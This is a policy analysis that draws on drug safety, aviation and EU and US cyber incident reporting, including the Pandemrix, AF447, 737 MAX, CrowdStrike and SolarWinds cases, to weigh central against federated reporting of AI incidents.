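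National authorities can combine pooled data with local knowledge. In Italy, regional centres and the national agency investigate a possible signal by examining individual cases in both the Italian database and EudraVigilance, according to *Signal management and risk minimization strategy*. If they judge the evidence sufficient, they enter the signal in an EU tracking tool. Of the 60 signals that EMA's committee assessed in 2025, national authorities had validated 27 and EMA 33. This split partly reflects which authority was responsible for each drug, so it doesn't show whether national or central analysts perform better.

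Giving companies access to the pool was less productive. In a pilot that began in February 2018, the EU required the makers of selected medicines to search EudraVigilance and notify regulators of new signals. By the end of 2025 they had sent 61 separate notifications, of which regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. The EU then dropped the requirement. Companies could also report findings through other channels, so these figures understate what they contributed. Even so, regulators could not have relied on these notifications to find problems.

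Regulators' own reviews mostly end without a confirmed problem too. EMA looked closely at 1,201 potential signals in 2025 and had sent 33 to the committee by the end of the year. Anyone planning a central body for AI incidents should expect it to do similar work, even if the reports are good.

### Two vaccine signals that began in small countries

In two European cases, national authorities acted first even though a central database already existed. The first involved Pandemrix, a swine flu vaccine that more than 30 million Europeans received from autumn 2009. On 18 August 2010, Sweden's medicines agency announced that it was investigating six reports of narcolepsy, a lasting sleep disorder, in vaccinated children and teenagers. Finland's public health institute recommended stopping the vaccinations on 24 August, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) announced a European review three days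 later.

The Finnish institute reported in February 2011 that people aged 4 to 19 who had received Pandemrix had about nine times the usual risk of narcolepsy. In July, EMA recommended restricting the vaccine's use in people under 20. Finland and Sweden had vaccinated a large share of their children with Pandemrix and had good national health records. Narcolepsy is rare in children, so specialists could notice a handful of extra cases.

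Pooling was less decisive in this case. A 2012 study of eight European countries confirmed the link in Finland and Sweden but was inconclusive for the others. Researchers later found a raised risk in countries such as Ireland and England. If regulators had required a clear pattern across Europe before acting, they would probably have acted later.

Events moved much faster with AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine in 2021:

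| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 March | Austria suspended one batch after a death and a second serious case involving blood clots |
| 11 March | Denmark paused the vaccine, and Norway and Iceland did the same |
| 15 March | Germany paused it after seven cases of a rare clot in the veins of the brain |
| 18 March | EMA's safety committee said that a link with rare clots was possible |
| 7 April | EMA concluded that unusual clots with low platelets were a very rare side effect |

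By 10 March, the EMA had pooled reports of 30 cases of blood clots of all kinds among nearly five million vaccinated people, no more than it would expect without a vaccine. Doctors saw the danger when they separated ordinary clots from an unusual combination of clots in rare places and a shortage of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. Hospital specialists in Norway and Germany worked out a likely mechanism within days.

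Before its April conclusion, EMA reviewed 86 EudraVigilance cases of clots in the brain or abdomen, from about 25 million vaccinated people in Europe and the UK. No small country could have collected that many cases in a month. The process took 31 days from Austria's decision, when the new filing route was already in force. But regulators were watching COVID-19 vaccines unusually closely, so the difference from Pandemrix cannot be attributed to the new route.

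These two cases suggest that doctors and national officials are good at recognising a distinctive harm, and that pooling reports helps establish how common it is. They cannot show whether national or pooled databases usually detect problems first, because people remember them partly for how dramatically they began at the national level. Neither case resembles the scattered omissions from patients' notes described in the last section, which few doctors would think unusual.

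### Questions sent to the data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also uses distributed analysis, through the Sentinel programme it launched in 2008. Insurers and health systems convert their patient records to a common data model (a shared structure, format and terminology) so that the same query can run on all of them. Because the records include patients who took a drug without harm, analysts can compare actual rates of illness.

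After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, doctors sent the agency many reports of serious bleeding, possibly because the drug was new and attracted attention. A query through Sentinel's pilot version, published by the FDA in 2012, found no higher rate of bleeding among new users of dabigatran than with warfarin, the older treatment. But a larger FDA study of older patients in 2014 found more bleeding in the stomach and intestines with dabigatran, alongside fewer strokes and deaths. The accuracy of quick answers from health records still depends on how well analysts allow for differences between patients.

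Distributed systems have a weaker record of finding problems nobody suspected. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* describes three recent Sentinel studies that searched for unknown side effects of specific drugs. None produced a new signal, although the results fit the drugs' known side effects. The same paper cites a review of more than 2,400 drug safety signals from 1986 to 2019. Only 2.9% of them were based on epidemiological data, and in most of those cases the data were used to check a suspicion that had arisen elsewhere.

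False alarms are also common. In a European pilot, researchers reviewed around 500 statistical signals from British general practice records and closed more than 400 during the first checks. The technology is newer than spontaneous reporting, so its share of discoveries may grow.

DARWIN EU, a network that EMA set up in 2022 with a coordinating centre in Rotterdam, works in much the same way with European health records. Regulators have discussed using it to gather more evidence while deciding whether a signal is valid. In both systems, distributed analysis mainly supplements a central collection of reports.

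### Missing reports, publicity and changing products

Most side effects never reach any database. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found a median under-reporting rate of 94%, with wide variation between studies. If AI incidents are similar, a better reporting form could speed up detection more than a better route for sending reports. When French researchers gave general practitioners a simpler reporting tool, average monthly reports rose from 3.7 to 13.0, according to *Evaluation of a simplified pharmacovigilance tool for general practitioners*. However, only 16.6% of the reports made with the tool were serious, compared with 36.8% of the others.

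Official attention has a less predictable effect on reporting. In *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020) found no immediate jump in reports for any of 11 substances that EMA had placed on a public list for closer monitoring. News coverage of a particular harm can have a stronger effect. An analyst who saw narcolepsy reports increase after August 2010 had to consider that doctors had started looking for it. Reports filed before the first headline are therefore usually more informative about a common cause.

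The most important difference between drugs and AI models is that a drug's composition stays the same. A report from 2004 and one from 2007 can count towards the same signal because both patients took the same substance. A foundation model can change several times a year under one name, as GPT-4o did, so reports about different versions may concern different faults.

Vaccine batches are a closer comparison. Austria initially suspended a single batch because a manufacturing fault was a plausible explanation, which it could do because the batch number was on record. Cases elsewhere then suggested that the vaccine itself was the cause. An authority with version numbers for AI models could similarly check whether a failure began with one update or was present all along. Many AI failures should also become apparent faster than narcolepsy, which can take months to diagnose. But if analysts took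 as long to gather reports as drug regulators often do, the developer might replace the faulty version before they finished.

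## Air accident investigations of parts that many airlines share

Airlines record which version of each important part an aircraft carries. International rules also require that fault reports go to the company that designed the aircraft, wherever it was flying, so the company can compare reports from airlines in different countries without waiting for national authorities to exchange them. Even so, two cases ended in disaster after the company and its regulator had recognised a common cause. These cases were the icing of Airbus speed probes before 2009 and the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019.

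### Reports that follow the aircraft

Annex 8 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, gives different duties to the state of registry and the state of design. The state of registry is the country that registers the aircraft, usually the airline's home country. The state of design is the country whose authority oversees the company responsible for the aircraft's design. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees Boeing, and the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, oversees Airbus.

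For large aircraft, the process works roughly as follows:

- The airline reports a fault to its own authority and to the design company.
- The state of registry must have a system that gets such information to the design company. According to Sofema Online's *ICAO Annex 8 State Responsibilities Related to Design & Production*, this applies to aeroplanes over 5,700 kg, which covers practically every airliner.
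- The design company looks for the cause and tells its own authority about faults that could make the aircraft unsafe.
- The state of design decides whether airlines must act, and sends any compulsory instruction to the countries that have the aircraft on their registers.
- Each of those countries adopts the instruction or makes its own assessment, as Sofema Online's *Airworthiness Considerations in Conformity with DOC 9760 Requirements* explains.

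The weakness of this arrangement is that the company is also the first to judge how serious a fault in its own product is. National authorities still have considerable power. Training slides by the FAA (2018) describe the state of registry as solely responsible for ensuring that each aircraft on its register conforms to the approved design. AI has no comparable way to trace a model through every product built on it, although *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends adverse event reporting for foundation models.

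### Reports that go to a country or a confidential collection

The EU also has a reporting system organised by country. Regulation 376/2014 gives pilots, engineers and air traffic controllers 72 hours to report a listed type of safety event, usually to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to report it to the authority of the country where it is based, so a Portuguese airline reports an incident over Brazil to the Portuguese authority. If the airline finds a safety risk, it must send the authority the first results of its analysis within 30 days and the final results normally within three months.

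The national authority stores the report in its own database and must copy it to the European Central Repository within 30 days of entering it. A report that took the full time allowed at every stage would reach the repository after 36 days, plus however long the authority took to enter it. The 40 days assumed for forwarding in the earlier hypothetical timetable is therefore plausible.

EASA and every national aviation authority in the EU can search the repository. But when the European Commission proposed the regulation in 2012, it acknowledged that the repository's data were incomplete and often poor. The regulation introduced compulsory fields, quality checks and a common method for rating risk. The compulsory fields include the aircraft's make, model and series, but not the version of a component such as a speed probe. An analyst could find every report about an Airbus A330 but would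 still have to read the descriptions to learn which probe each aircraft carried, and the descriptions might not include it. As with the EU's drug database, better data alone do not show that anyone finds shared faults sooner.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which dates from 1976, collects confidential reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew across the United States. People who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA's analysts can phone the reporter before removing identifying details, and can alert the FAA or a manufacturer to a hazard. As with reports of drug side effects, the number of reports about a problem is a poor guide to how common it is. Removing identifying details protects the reporter but makes it harder for anyone outside NASA to tell whether two reports describe the same event.

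### The speed probes before Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The fullest account is the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. Ice crystals had probably blocked the aircraft's Pitot probes, small tubes that face the airflow and measure its pressure so that computers can calculate the speed. The readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The displays showed the wrong speed for little more than a minute at most, but by then the pilots had pulled the aircraft into a climb that ended in a stall from which they never recovered.

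Several airlines had already reported wrong speeds on A330s by 2001, when the French aviation authority (DGAC) ordered airlines to replace the original probes by the end of 2003. They could choose newer models made by Goodrich or Thales. Reporting by product had worked, because the authority responsible for the design had learned of a shared fault and required a repair everywhere.

The newer probes could also ice up. Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines told Airbus about 16 incidents on the A330 and the similar A340 in which water or ice might have blocked at least two probes. Nine of these happened in 2008 and three in early 2009. Airlines with such incidents included Air France, Air Caraïbes, Qatar Airways, TAM of Brazil and the American carrier Northwest.

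| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2007 | Airbus recommended a newer Thales probe but did not require it |
| 17 September 2008 | The DGAC sent EASA a letter from the director of Air Caraïbes about two incidents, and asked whether EASA would make the new probe compulsory |
| 10–11 December 2008 | Airbus showed EASA 17 cases since 2003, nine of them from 2008, and could not explain the increase |
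| 30 March 2009 | EASA told the DGAC that the replacement would remain voluntary |
| 27 April 2009 | Air France began the process of replacing the probes on all its A330s and A340s |
| 21–29 May 2009 | Five more incidents occurred, one of them between Rio and Paris |
| 30 May 2009 | Air France modified its first aircraft |
| 1 June 2009 | Flight 447 crashed with the older Thales probes |

EASA took over responsibility for the A330's continuing safety from the DGAC in stages. When it received the files in November 2005, it learned of one incident from 2003. It heard of no others on these aircraft until the Air Caraïbes letter almost three years later, although Airbus had been receiving reports throughout.

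The gap arose from how Airbus classified the incidents. It rated the loss of speed readings "major", the second lowest of the four severity levels in aviation rules (minor, major, critical and catastrophic). Under the procedure EASA had approved, Airbus had to notify the agency of events that could make the aircraft unsafe, but could close less serious ones itself. For each of the 16 incidents, it concluded that the aircraft's systems had worked as designed and kept the classification. The guidance let repeated events count as an unsafe condition only if they were likely to have sufficiently serious consequences.

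The classification assumed that trained pilots who lost their speed readings would recognise the problem and follow a procedure for setting the aircraft's pitch and engine power. After the accident, BEA studied 13 earlier incidents and found no evidence that any of the crews had applied the procedure. Four crews had not correctly identified the problem. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe flight limits, which helps explain why the incidents had looked manageable.

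Airbus, Air France and the authorities had therefore recognised that the probes were icing up, but they had not compared how the pilots responded and so missed a pattern that made the icing more dangerous. At Air France, the aircraft maintenance department handled most of the follow-up. The airline concluded in autumn 2008 that the incidents did not immediately affect flight safety. A bulletin to its pilots that November described six of the incidents but did not repeat the procedure.

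Another, more defensible cause of the delay was doubt about whether the newer Thales probe would help. Airbus told Air France in autumn 2008 that the newer probe was unlikely to perform better in ice crystals, and in November it removed the claim about icing from its recommendation. Thales tested both models in February 2009 and found that the newer one did better, though no wind tunnel could reproduce all the conditions at high altitude. Airbus passed on the result on 15 April. That same week, two aircraft already fitted with the newer probes lost their speed readings, according to the incident list in an earlier BEA interim report. Compulsory replacement would probably have reduced the risk without removing it, while better pilot training would not have depended on which probe an aircraft had.

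### What a fuller collection of reports might have changed

By November 2009 Airbus had identified 32 such incidents from before the accident, twelve of which it learned about only afterwards. Of the 32, 22 had happened by the end of 2008. Airbus had shown EASA 17 cases in December 2008, roughly three-quarters of the 22 it later identified.

The 17 cases were enough to show that incidents had become more frequent. Eight dated from late 2003 to the end of 2007, or about two a year, and nine from 2008. If the earlier rate had continued, the chance of nine or more in 2008 would have been about 0.02%, using the same Poisson calculation as for the hypothetical hospital reports. A larger fleet or better reporting might account for some of the rise. Airbus and EASA both noticed it, and less than three months before the crash, EASA asked for an annual review to follow the trend.

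The missing quarter of the cases probably would not have changed EASA's decision in December. Earlier notice might have mattered more. If Airbus had forwarded every report from 2005 onward, EASA would have had years instead of months to order tests or question the assumption about pilots. But EASA might still have done little with two reports a year, all about flights that landed safely.

Unreported incidents were probably a bigger problem than slow forwarding. One airline outside France searched its flight recordings from June 2006 onwards and found 14 losses of speed readings, of which crews had reported only four. Air France's pilots had reported nine incidents by the time of the crash, and a later search of the airline's recordings found six more from 2008. The airlines already had this evidence, but nobody had looked for it. Sending pilots' reports somewhere new would not have uncovered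 it, but routinely searching the recordings might have.

France's national authority may have had enough reports to see the pattern on its own. Air France pilots had filed six reports by the end of September 2008, and Air Caraïbes had recorded two incidents. The authority maintained a national database, but it received around 7,000 safety reports from Air France, along with the records of 52 weekly safety meetings. BEA found that the reports did not always show how serious an event was, and that the volume of reports made the important ones harder to pick out. The director of a much smaller airline eventually brought the problem to EASA's attention by letter.

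The French investigation of the accident was so comprehensive that Australia's transport safety investigator, which had opened its own inquiry, made no additional recommendations on the Pitot tubes (ATSB 2011). EASA updated the technical standards for Pitot tubes and began work on new certification rules for flight in icing conditions.

French courts have disagreed about whether Airbus and Air France should have acted sooner. A court acquitted both companies in 2023, but the Paris Court of Appeal convicted them of involuntary manslaughter on 21 May 2026. It called the crash a "foretold catastrophe", according to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*. According to JBizNews' *Airbus and Air France Convicted of Manslaughter in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, the court found that Airbus underestimated the danger and gave airlines too little warning. Airbus (2026) announced an appeal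 to France's highest court and noted that investigating judges had dismissed the case in 2019. The disagreement suggests that, even with all the reports available, it was not obvious how much action they justified.

### The Boeing 737 MAX between two crashes

With the 737 MAX, the common cause became clear much faster. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had repeatedly activated MCAS, flight control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single bad reading could trigger it.

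Another crew had survived the same malfunction in the same aircraft the day before. Indonesia's accident investigators found that this crew's written report left out important details, including a continuous stall warning and the steps the pilots had taken to regain control. A more complete report might have kept the aircraft on the ground. The airline could have acted on it that night, so a national or international database would not have been the natural remedy.

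Boeing warned airlines about the faulty sensor readings on 6 November, and the FAA issued an emergency instruction the next day, nine days after the crash. Through the state-of-design system, the warning had quickly reached airlines worldwide. But the instruction told pilots to use an existing procedure and did not mention MCAS. Boeing described the software to airlines a few days later and began working on a fix while the aircraft stayed in service.

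In December 2018, FAA specialists estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody corrected the software. A US House committee's investigation made the estimate public a year later. On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after MCAS pushed its nose down, killing all 157 people on board.

More reports from other airlines would probably have added little during those 132 days. In November 2018, American pilots reported to ASRS that the nose of a 737 MAX had dropped just after they switched on the autopilot. But MCAS operated only with the autopilot off, so these pilots had probably met a different problem. An analyst who grouped reports by aircraft model alone could have confused the two.

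Boeing and the FAA knew which software was involved. They had to decide whether the aircraft could keep flying until the correction was ready, which depended on how reliably pilots would recognise the malfunction and respond. Airbus had made a similar assumption about pilots when it classified the loss of speed readings. In both cases, the people assessing the risk relied on a written procedure without enough evidence that surprised crews would use it.

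The days after the second crash also show the value of letting countries ground aircraft independently. China grounded its 737 MAX aircraft on 11 March and EASA suspended flights in Europe on 12 March. The FAA, the authority for the state of design, followed on 13 March, citing new evidence of similarities between the crashes. Countries that acted earlier had less evidence, and would have grounded the aircraft needlessly and at great expense if the crashes had turned out to be unrelated. But if the state of design alone had held the power to ground the aircraft, other countries would have had to wait for the FAA to protect their passengers.

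### Missing reports and late decisions

The two histories suggest that different delays need different remedies. Before September 2008, Airbus had reports about the speed probes that EASA lacked, and sending EASA a copy of each would have closed that gap. Faster forwarding could not have shortened the later delays, because the regulators already had the main facts. EASA had most of the known cases from December 2008, and the FAA had a named cause and its own estimate of the danger during the 737 MAX's last months in service before the grounding.

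A regulator could also address late decisions by setting a deadline for deciding how to respond to a rise in incidents, requiring an independent reviewer to check the manufacturer's classification, or asking for evidence that users respond to the failure as the manufacturer expects. For the probes, checking what crews had done on earlier flights would have tested the weakest assumption. None of these measures requires all reports to go to one office, although a reviewer who could see only one country's reports would have had fewer crews to study.

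The 737 MAX is the stronger evidence that authorities can fail to act on what they know, because the FAA made its estimate before the second crash. The Air France case is more mixed and does not prove that pooling reports was irrelevant, since reports were missing, the remedy was uncertain and the pilots' reactions contributed to the accident.

Accident reports are also a biased sample. Investigators wrote hundreds of pages about these probes and looked for earlier warnings because an aircraft had crashed. Manufacturers and regulators close many other sets of incidents that never lead to a death, and few people study whether they were right to. If EASA had made every recommended repair compulsory, it would have prevented some accidents but imposed much unnecessary work. Successful interventions are just as hard to identify, since nobody can tell, for example, whether the 2001 order to replace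 the first probes prevented a crash.

Investigators also have better evidence than anyone had before the accident. BEA had the flight recorders, which search teams raised from the seabed 23 months later, and had asked airlines to re-examine old flights. The pattern therefore looks clearer in the final list of incidents than it did in any file at the time.

Two crashes cannot show how often regulators miss a shared fault or how long they usually take to recognise one. A fairer sample would include every problem that Airbus brought to its regular safety meetings with EASA over several years, whether or not an accident followed. For each problem, researchers would need the dates when the first airline noticed it, Airbus matched the reports, EASA learned of it and someone decided what to do.

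## Cyber incident reporting in operation and under official review

The speed probe icing incidents were spread over several years, but a faulty software update can reach every country in little more than an hour. Cyber incident reporting has had to cope with that speed for decades, which makes it the closest parallel to AI incident reporting. As with foundation models, one supplier's fault can affect thousands of organisations. Unlike most drug safety reports, cyber reports can also contain details that would help an attacker. The EU has evaluated its own federated system for these reports, and its financial supervisors have compared a federated system with a central hub.

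### Response teams and the NIS2 network

A computer security incident response team, usually called a CSIRT or CERT, helps organisations deal with cyberattacks and other computer failures. It receives reports, warns others who may be exposed and advises on repairs. The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), or NIS2, requires every member state to have at least one CSIRT, an authority that supervises companies and a "single point of contact" that deals with other countries.

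NIS2 covers most medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. After a significant incident, an organisation must file three reports with its national CSIRT or authority:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, which indicates whether it could affect other countries;
- a fuller notification within 72 hours, with a first assessment of how serious the incident is;
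- a final report within a month of that notification, including the likely root cause.

The national body should send initial feedback within 24 hours where possible, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

If an incident concerns two or more member states, the national body must inform the other affected states and ENISA. But someone first has to recognise that the incident concerns more than one state. Two hospitals in different member states whose software fails for the same reason might both describe their incidents as purely national.

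Countries also share summaries of incidents, but more slowly. Under Article 23 of the directive, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, each single point of contact sends ENISA anonymised, aggregated data every three months, and ENISA shares its findings every six months. News of an incident just after one summary could take about nine months to reach other countries this way, and the data need not name the product that failed. According to the recitals of the first NIS directive, reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, its summaries left out companies' identities because they weren't needed for exchanging best practice. Anonymity is reasonable for making policy, but it makes the summaries nearly useless for recognising a shared cause.

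National teams can also exchange information directly through the CSIRTs network, for which ENISA provides the secretariat. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the network met twice a week and produced nine reports. Specialists who know each other can pass on a warning in minutes, but much of this exchange is voluntary.

### Why countries rarely warned each other

The first NIS directive, which member states had to put into national law by May 2018, required authorities to warn other countries about incidents that significantly affected essential services there. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2020) found that authorities "rarely made use of" this procedure.

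One reason was that authorities had few incidents to pass on. In the 2019 reporting round, one member state received 266 reports from operators of essential services, six received one or none, and the others received between two and 31. Each country set its own thresholds, based on factors such as the number of users affected and the length of the disruption, and most set them high. The formal evaluation of the directive, circulated by the Council of the European Union, found that hardly any incident in the previous two years had reached a threshold. A fault that caused modest trouble in each of ten countries would have stayed below the threshold in every one.

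Countries also differed in which organisations they required to report. Together they had designated 15,676 operators, 10,897 of them in Finland. In some countries nearly every hospital had to report, while in others major hospitals did not.

The Commission also blamed the wording of the law, which told authorities to inform each other without specifying a procedure or a common purpose. Many authorities treated cooperation as voluntary. The available guidance, including a document from the NIS Cooperation Group (2018) on informing other countries about incidents at digital service providers, was not binding. Operators also risked little by failing to report, since the Commission knew of no case in which an authority had imposed a penalty under the directive.

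Most respondents to the evaluation thought the single points of contact coordinated effectively across borders, but some said important information often went missing or reached the wrong people. National authorities complained of too little money and too few staff, and some had taken on the new work without hiring anyone. Operators often bought early warnings from commercial services instead.

The Commission was proposing to replace the directive, so it had reason to emphasise its faults. The evidence also came mostly from interviews and surveys, and some countries had only recently passed their national laws. But these limitations do not easily account for the low number of reports, which suggests that the network failed mainly because too little information entered it. A central body that received the same few reports would also have had little to compare.

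NIS2 sets common deadlines and much higher maximum penalties. Many countries were late to adopt it, and in May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of them. The Commission's first review of NIS2 is due by October 2027, so there is no comparable official record yet of whether countries now warn each other more often.

### The financial supervisors' comparison of three models

Banks, insurers and other financial firms follow a separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. A firm must report a major computer incident to its national authority within four hours of classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it.

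DORA also required the EU's three financial supervisory authorities (the ESAs) to study whether firms should report to a single EU hub instead. They published their *Report on the feasibility for further centralisation of reporting* on the day DORA took effect, according to EIOPA's *ESAs publish study on feasibility of further centralisation* (2025). The report is the closest thing to an official comparison of federated and centralised incident reporting, and it considers three models.

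| Model | Who receives a firm's report first | How other authorities get it | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, as DORA requires | The national authority | The national authority forwards it to several bodies, and the ESAs alert other countries | January 2025 |
| Data sharing | The national authority | The national authority enters it in a shared system, which distributes it automatically | Within three years |
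| Central hub | The hub | The hub notifies each authority concerned and gives it access | In five years or more |

The baseline is federated reporting with substantial central elements. National authorities send reports to a joint tool built on an ENISA system, and the ESAs, the European Central Bank (ECB) and ENISA then consider whether other countries need to know. Authorities must generally forward reports "in a timely manner", but reports about the largest banks must go to the ECB "immediately". As in the AI Act, only firms face deadlines set in hours or days.

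Under the hub, national authorities would have access to the reports and would still be the firm's first contact for supervision and follow-up. In that respect, the hub resembles simultaneous filing more than a system in which a central office works alone.

In 2023, the ESAs asked national and EU authorities what they expected of a hub. The highest-scoring benefit was quicker access to reports for every relevant authority. Earlier recognition of several attacks on different firms or sectors ranked sixth of the eight benefits. The highest-scoring risk was unauthorised access to sensitive data. Several authorities also feared that reports from firms they supervised would reach them late, or that they would lose immediate contact with those firms.

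Market participants and other members of the ESAs' advisory groups were more enthusiastic about the hub. In a 2024 questionnaire, ten preferred the hub, seven data sharing and two the baseline. The sample is tiny, and both they and the national authorities had interests at stake, since many firms would file fewer forms under a hub and the authorities had already paid for their own systems.

The ESAs found that all three models would cost roughly the same overall. One platform would normally be cheaper than many, but national authorities had to build their own by January 2025 anyway, so a hub would save money only in the longer term. The estimate of five years or more is mainly due to the need to amend the law, agree on who runs the hub and connect it to national systems, rather than to the technology. Four software suppliers gave rough prices of €125,000 to €180,000 a year, and three of them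 thought they could install their product within six months.

The ESAs concluded that a hub was feasible and could get reports to other countries faster. But because national systems already existed, they saw limited reason to switch for DORA alone, and thought a hub would be more worthwhile if it also covered computer incidents in other sectors. This is mainly an argument about sunk costs. It may apply less to AI regulators, since many of their reporting systems do not exist yet, but it will apply to them too once every member state has built its own.

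The study could not measure detection delay because the baseline was not yet operating when the ESAs wrote the report. They also had no reliable estimate of how many reports to expect. Their 32 requirements for any future system include linking successive reports about one incident and supporting statistics and warnings, but do not explicitly include grouping separate incidents that share a cause. The ESAs do list finding links between incidents among the tasks of the Polish financial supervisor's response team. A hub where nobody had that task could distribute reports faster without recognising shared failures any sooner.

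Older data may allow a better test. Before DORA, some large banks reported cyber incidents directly to the ECB, while banks in some other countries reported through their national authorities. Comparing how long similar reports took to reach the ECB by each route would show how much time the extra step added, though not whether anyone found more causes shared across incidents.

DORA also requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and make it available to the authorities. This could help more than a hub would. If three banks report failures on the same morning, an analyst can check whether they share a supplier, even if none of the banks blamed one. The register may not show which foundation model, or which version of it, a supplier's product uses, but it is a much better starting point than the AI Act's draft form.

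### One notice to two recipients

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness in their product, according to a table by the law firm Taylor Wessing. A fuller notice follows within 72 hours. One filing on the shared platform reaches both a national CSIRT and ENISA. The platform also takes reports of severe incidents that affect a product's security.

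The national CSIRT must normally pass the notice without delay to its counterparts in the countries where the product is available. Under Article 16 of the Act, it may wait in exceptional circumstances if there are good security reasons, for example while the manufacturer is preparing a coordinated announcement, but only for as long as strictly necessary. It must immediately tell ENISA why it is waiting and when it expects to forward the notice.

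ENISA still has the full notice in such a case. A stricter exception lets the CSIRT keep most of the details from ENISA as well, if the manufacturer indicates one of the following:

- attackers have exploited the weakness only in that CSIRT's country, as far as anyone knows;
- sharing the details would harm that country's essential interests;
- sharing them would itself create an imminent and high security risk.

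Even then, ENISA learns that a notice exists, which product it concerns and roughly how attackers are exploiting the weakness. A central analyst could therefore still see that several notices concern the same product, if they describe it precisely enough. If ENISA thinks the whole EU market may be at risk, it can recommend that the CSIRT release the rest of the notice, but it cannot order this. The platform is less than three months old, so there is not yet enough evidence to judge how often CSIRTs use these exceptions or how much they slow detection.

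The idea of one filing for several authorities dates back to at least 2021, when a paper from the Council of the EU asked whether national entry points could be connected so that one report of a cross-border incident would alert every country concerned. NIS2 did not go that far, but its recitals (*NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*) encourage countries with a national entry point to use it for reports under other EU laws too.

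In November 2025 the Commission proposed an EU-wide single entry point, run by ENISA, for reports under NIS2, DORA, data protection law and several other acts. A companion bill led to the AI Act amendments of July 2026, but the entry point still seems to be only a proposal. As drafted, it would pass reports to the authorities named in existing laws. Companies would no longer have to describe one incident on several forms, but the proposal would not require anyone to compare the reports.

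The United States chose to centralise cyber incident reporting for its critical infrastructure. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), companies will have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a draft in April 2024 and later delayed the final version's target date from October 2025 to May 2026. The Act therefore offers little evidence so far about how well central reporting works.

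CIRCIA addresses one weakness of the European laws by requiring other federal agencies that receive a cyber incident report to pass it to CISA within 24 hours. If national authorities in the EU had the same deadline for AI incidents, most of the 40-day forwarding delay in the earlier hypothetical timetable would disappear, and companies could still file in the same place. CIRCIA also limits the government's use of reports to regulate the companies that file them, which should make companies more willing to report.

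### Hours for CrowdStrike, months for SolarWinds

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals, banks and broadcasters lost access to their systems.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 04:09 | CrowdStrike released the update |
| 05:20 | Its staff wrote on the Reddit forum that they had widespread reports of crashes |
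| 05:27 | It withdrew the update |
| 09:45 | Its chief executive said publicly that the cause was a faulty update and not a cyberattack |

Microsoft later estimated that 8.5 million devices had crashed. The supplier identified the common cause and withdrew the update within 78 minutes, while customers were still discussing the crashes online. A company that took the full 24 hours NIS2 allows for an early warning would have told its national authority nothing new. Government agencies were more useful in passing on repair instructions and warning about fraudsters posing as technical support.

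Part of Microsoft's cloud service had failed about six hours before the update, for an unrelated reason, and some early news reports treated the two failures as one. An authority that grouped incidents only by date and by the words "Microsoft" or "Windows" could have made the same mistake.

The CrowdStrike fault was unusually easy to recognise. Computers stopped working at once, and technicians could see which file had caused the crash. CrowdStrike controlled the update and received complaints from all over the world. An AI model that started leaving lines out of patients' notes would produce none of these clues on the first morning, so 78 minutes is closer to the best case for a shared failure than to a typical one.

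The SolarWinds case of 2020 is a better guide to silent failures. From March that year, attackers hid malicious code in updates to network management software made by SolarWinds, an American company, and up to 18,000 customers installed the updates. The security company FireEye discovered the tampering in December while investigating a break-in to its own network, about nine months after the first tampered updates went out.

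Others had held pieces of the evidence for months. According to a 2023 investigation by the magazine *Wired*, the US Justice Department noticed suspicious activity involving the software in late May 2020 and called in outside investigators, who contacted SolarWinds, but nobody found the cause. Another security company, Volexity, came to suspect the same software that summer while investigating a break-in at a think tank. A central file that recorded the product's name in both cases might have prompted a closer search. That search might also have failed, because SolarWinds had already looked and found nothing, and the attackers were trying to stay hidden. A faulty AI model would usually be easier to examine once someone had a reason to do so.

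### Secrecy and the central store

The main objection to sending every report to one place is that the collection would be valuable to criminals and foreign governments. Anyone who broke into it could learn about unrepaired weaknesses in many countries at once. In December 2020, for example, intruders gained access to documents about COVID-19 vaccines at the European Medicines Agency, and some of them later appeared online.

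Keeping reports in separate national systems limits what a single break-in exposes, but a national system is not necessarily safer than a central one. CISA disclosed in 2024 that intruders had entered an online system holding security information about American chemical plants, though it found no evidence that they had taken any. A small country may also have fewer specialists to protect its data than a central agency does.

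The secrecy objection to central reporting also applies to most federated systems, because they forward copies, and it is nearly as strong when they forward full reports immediately. The ESAs pointed out that DORA's baseline already puts reports in a central database. They judged the overall security risk of a full hub to be only marginally higher, provided that national authorities also kept copies. Without those copies, a failure of the hub could leave every authority without the data, which is a good reason to prefer simultaneous filing to a hub that holds the only copy.

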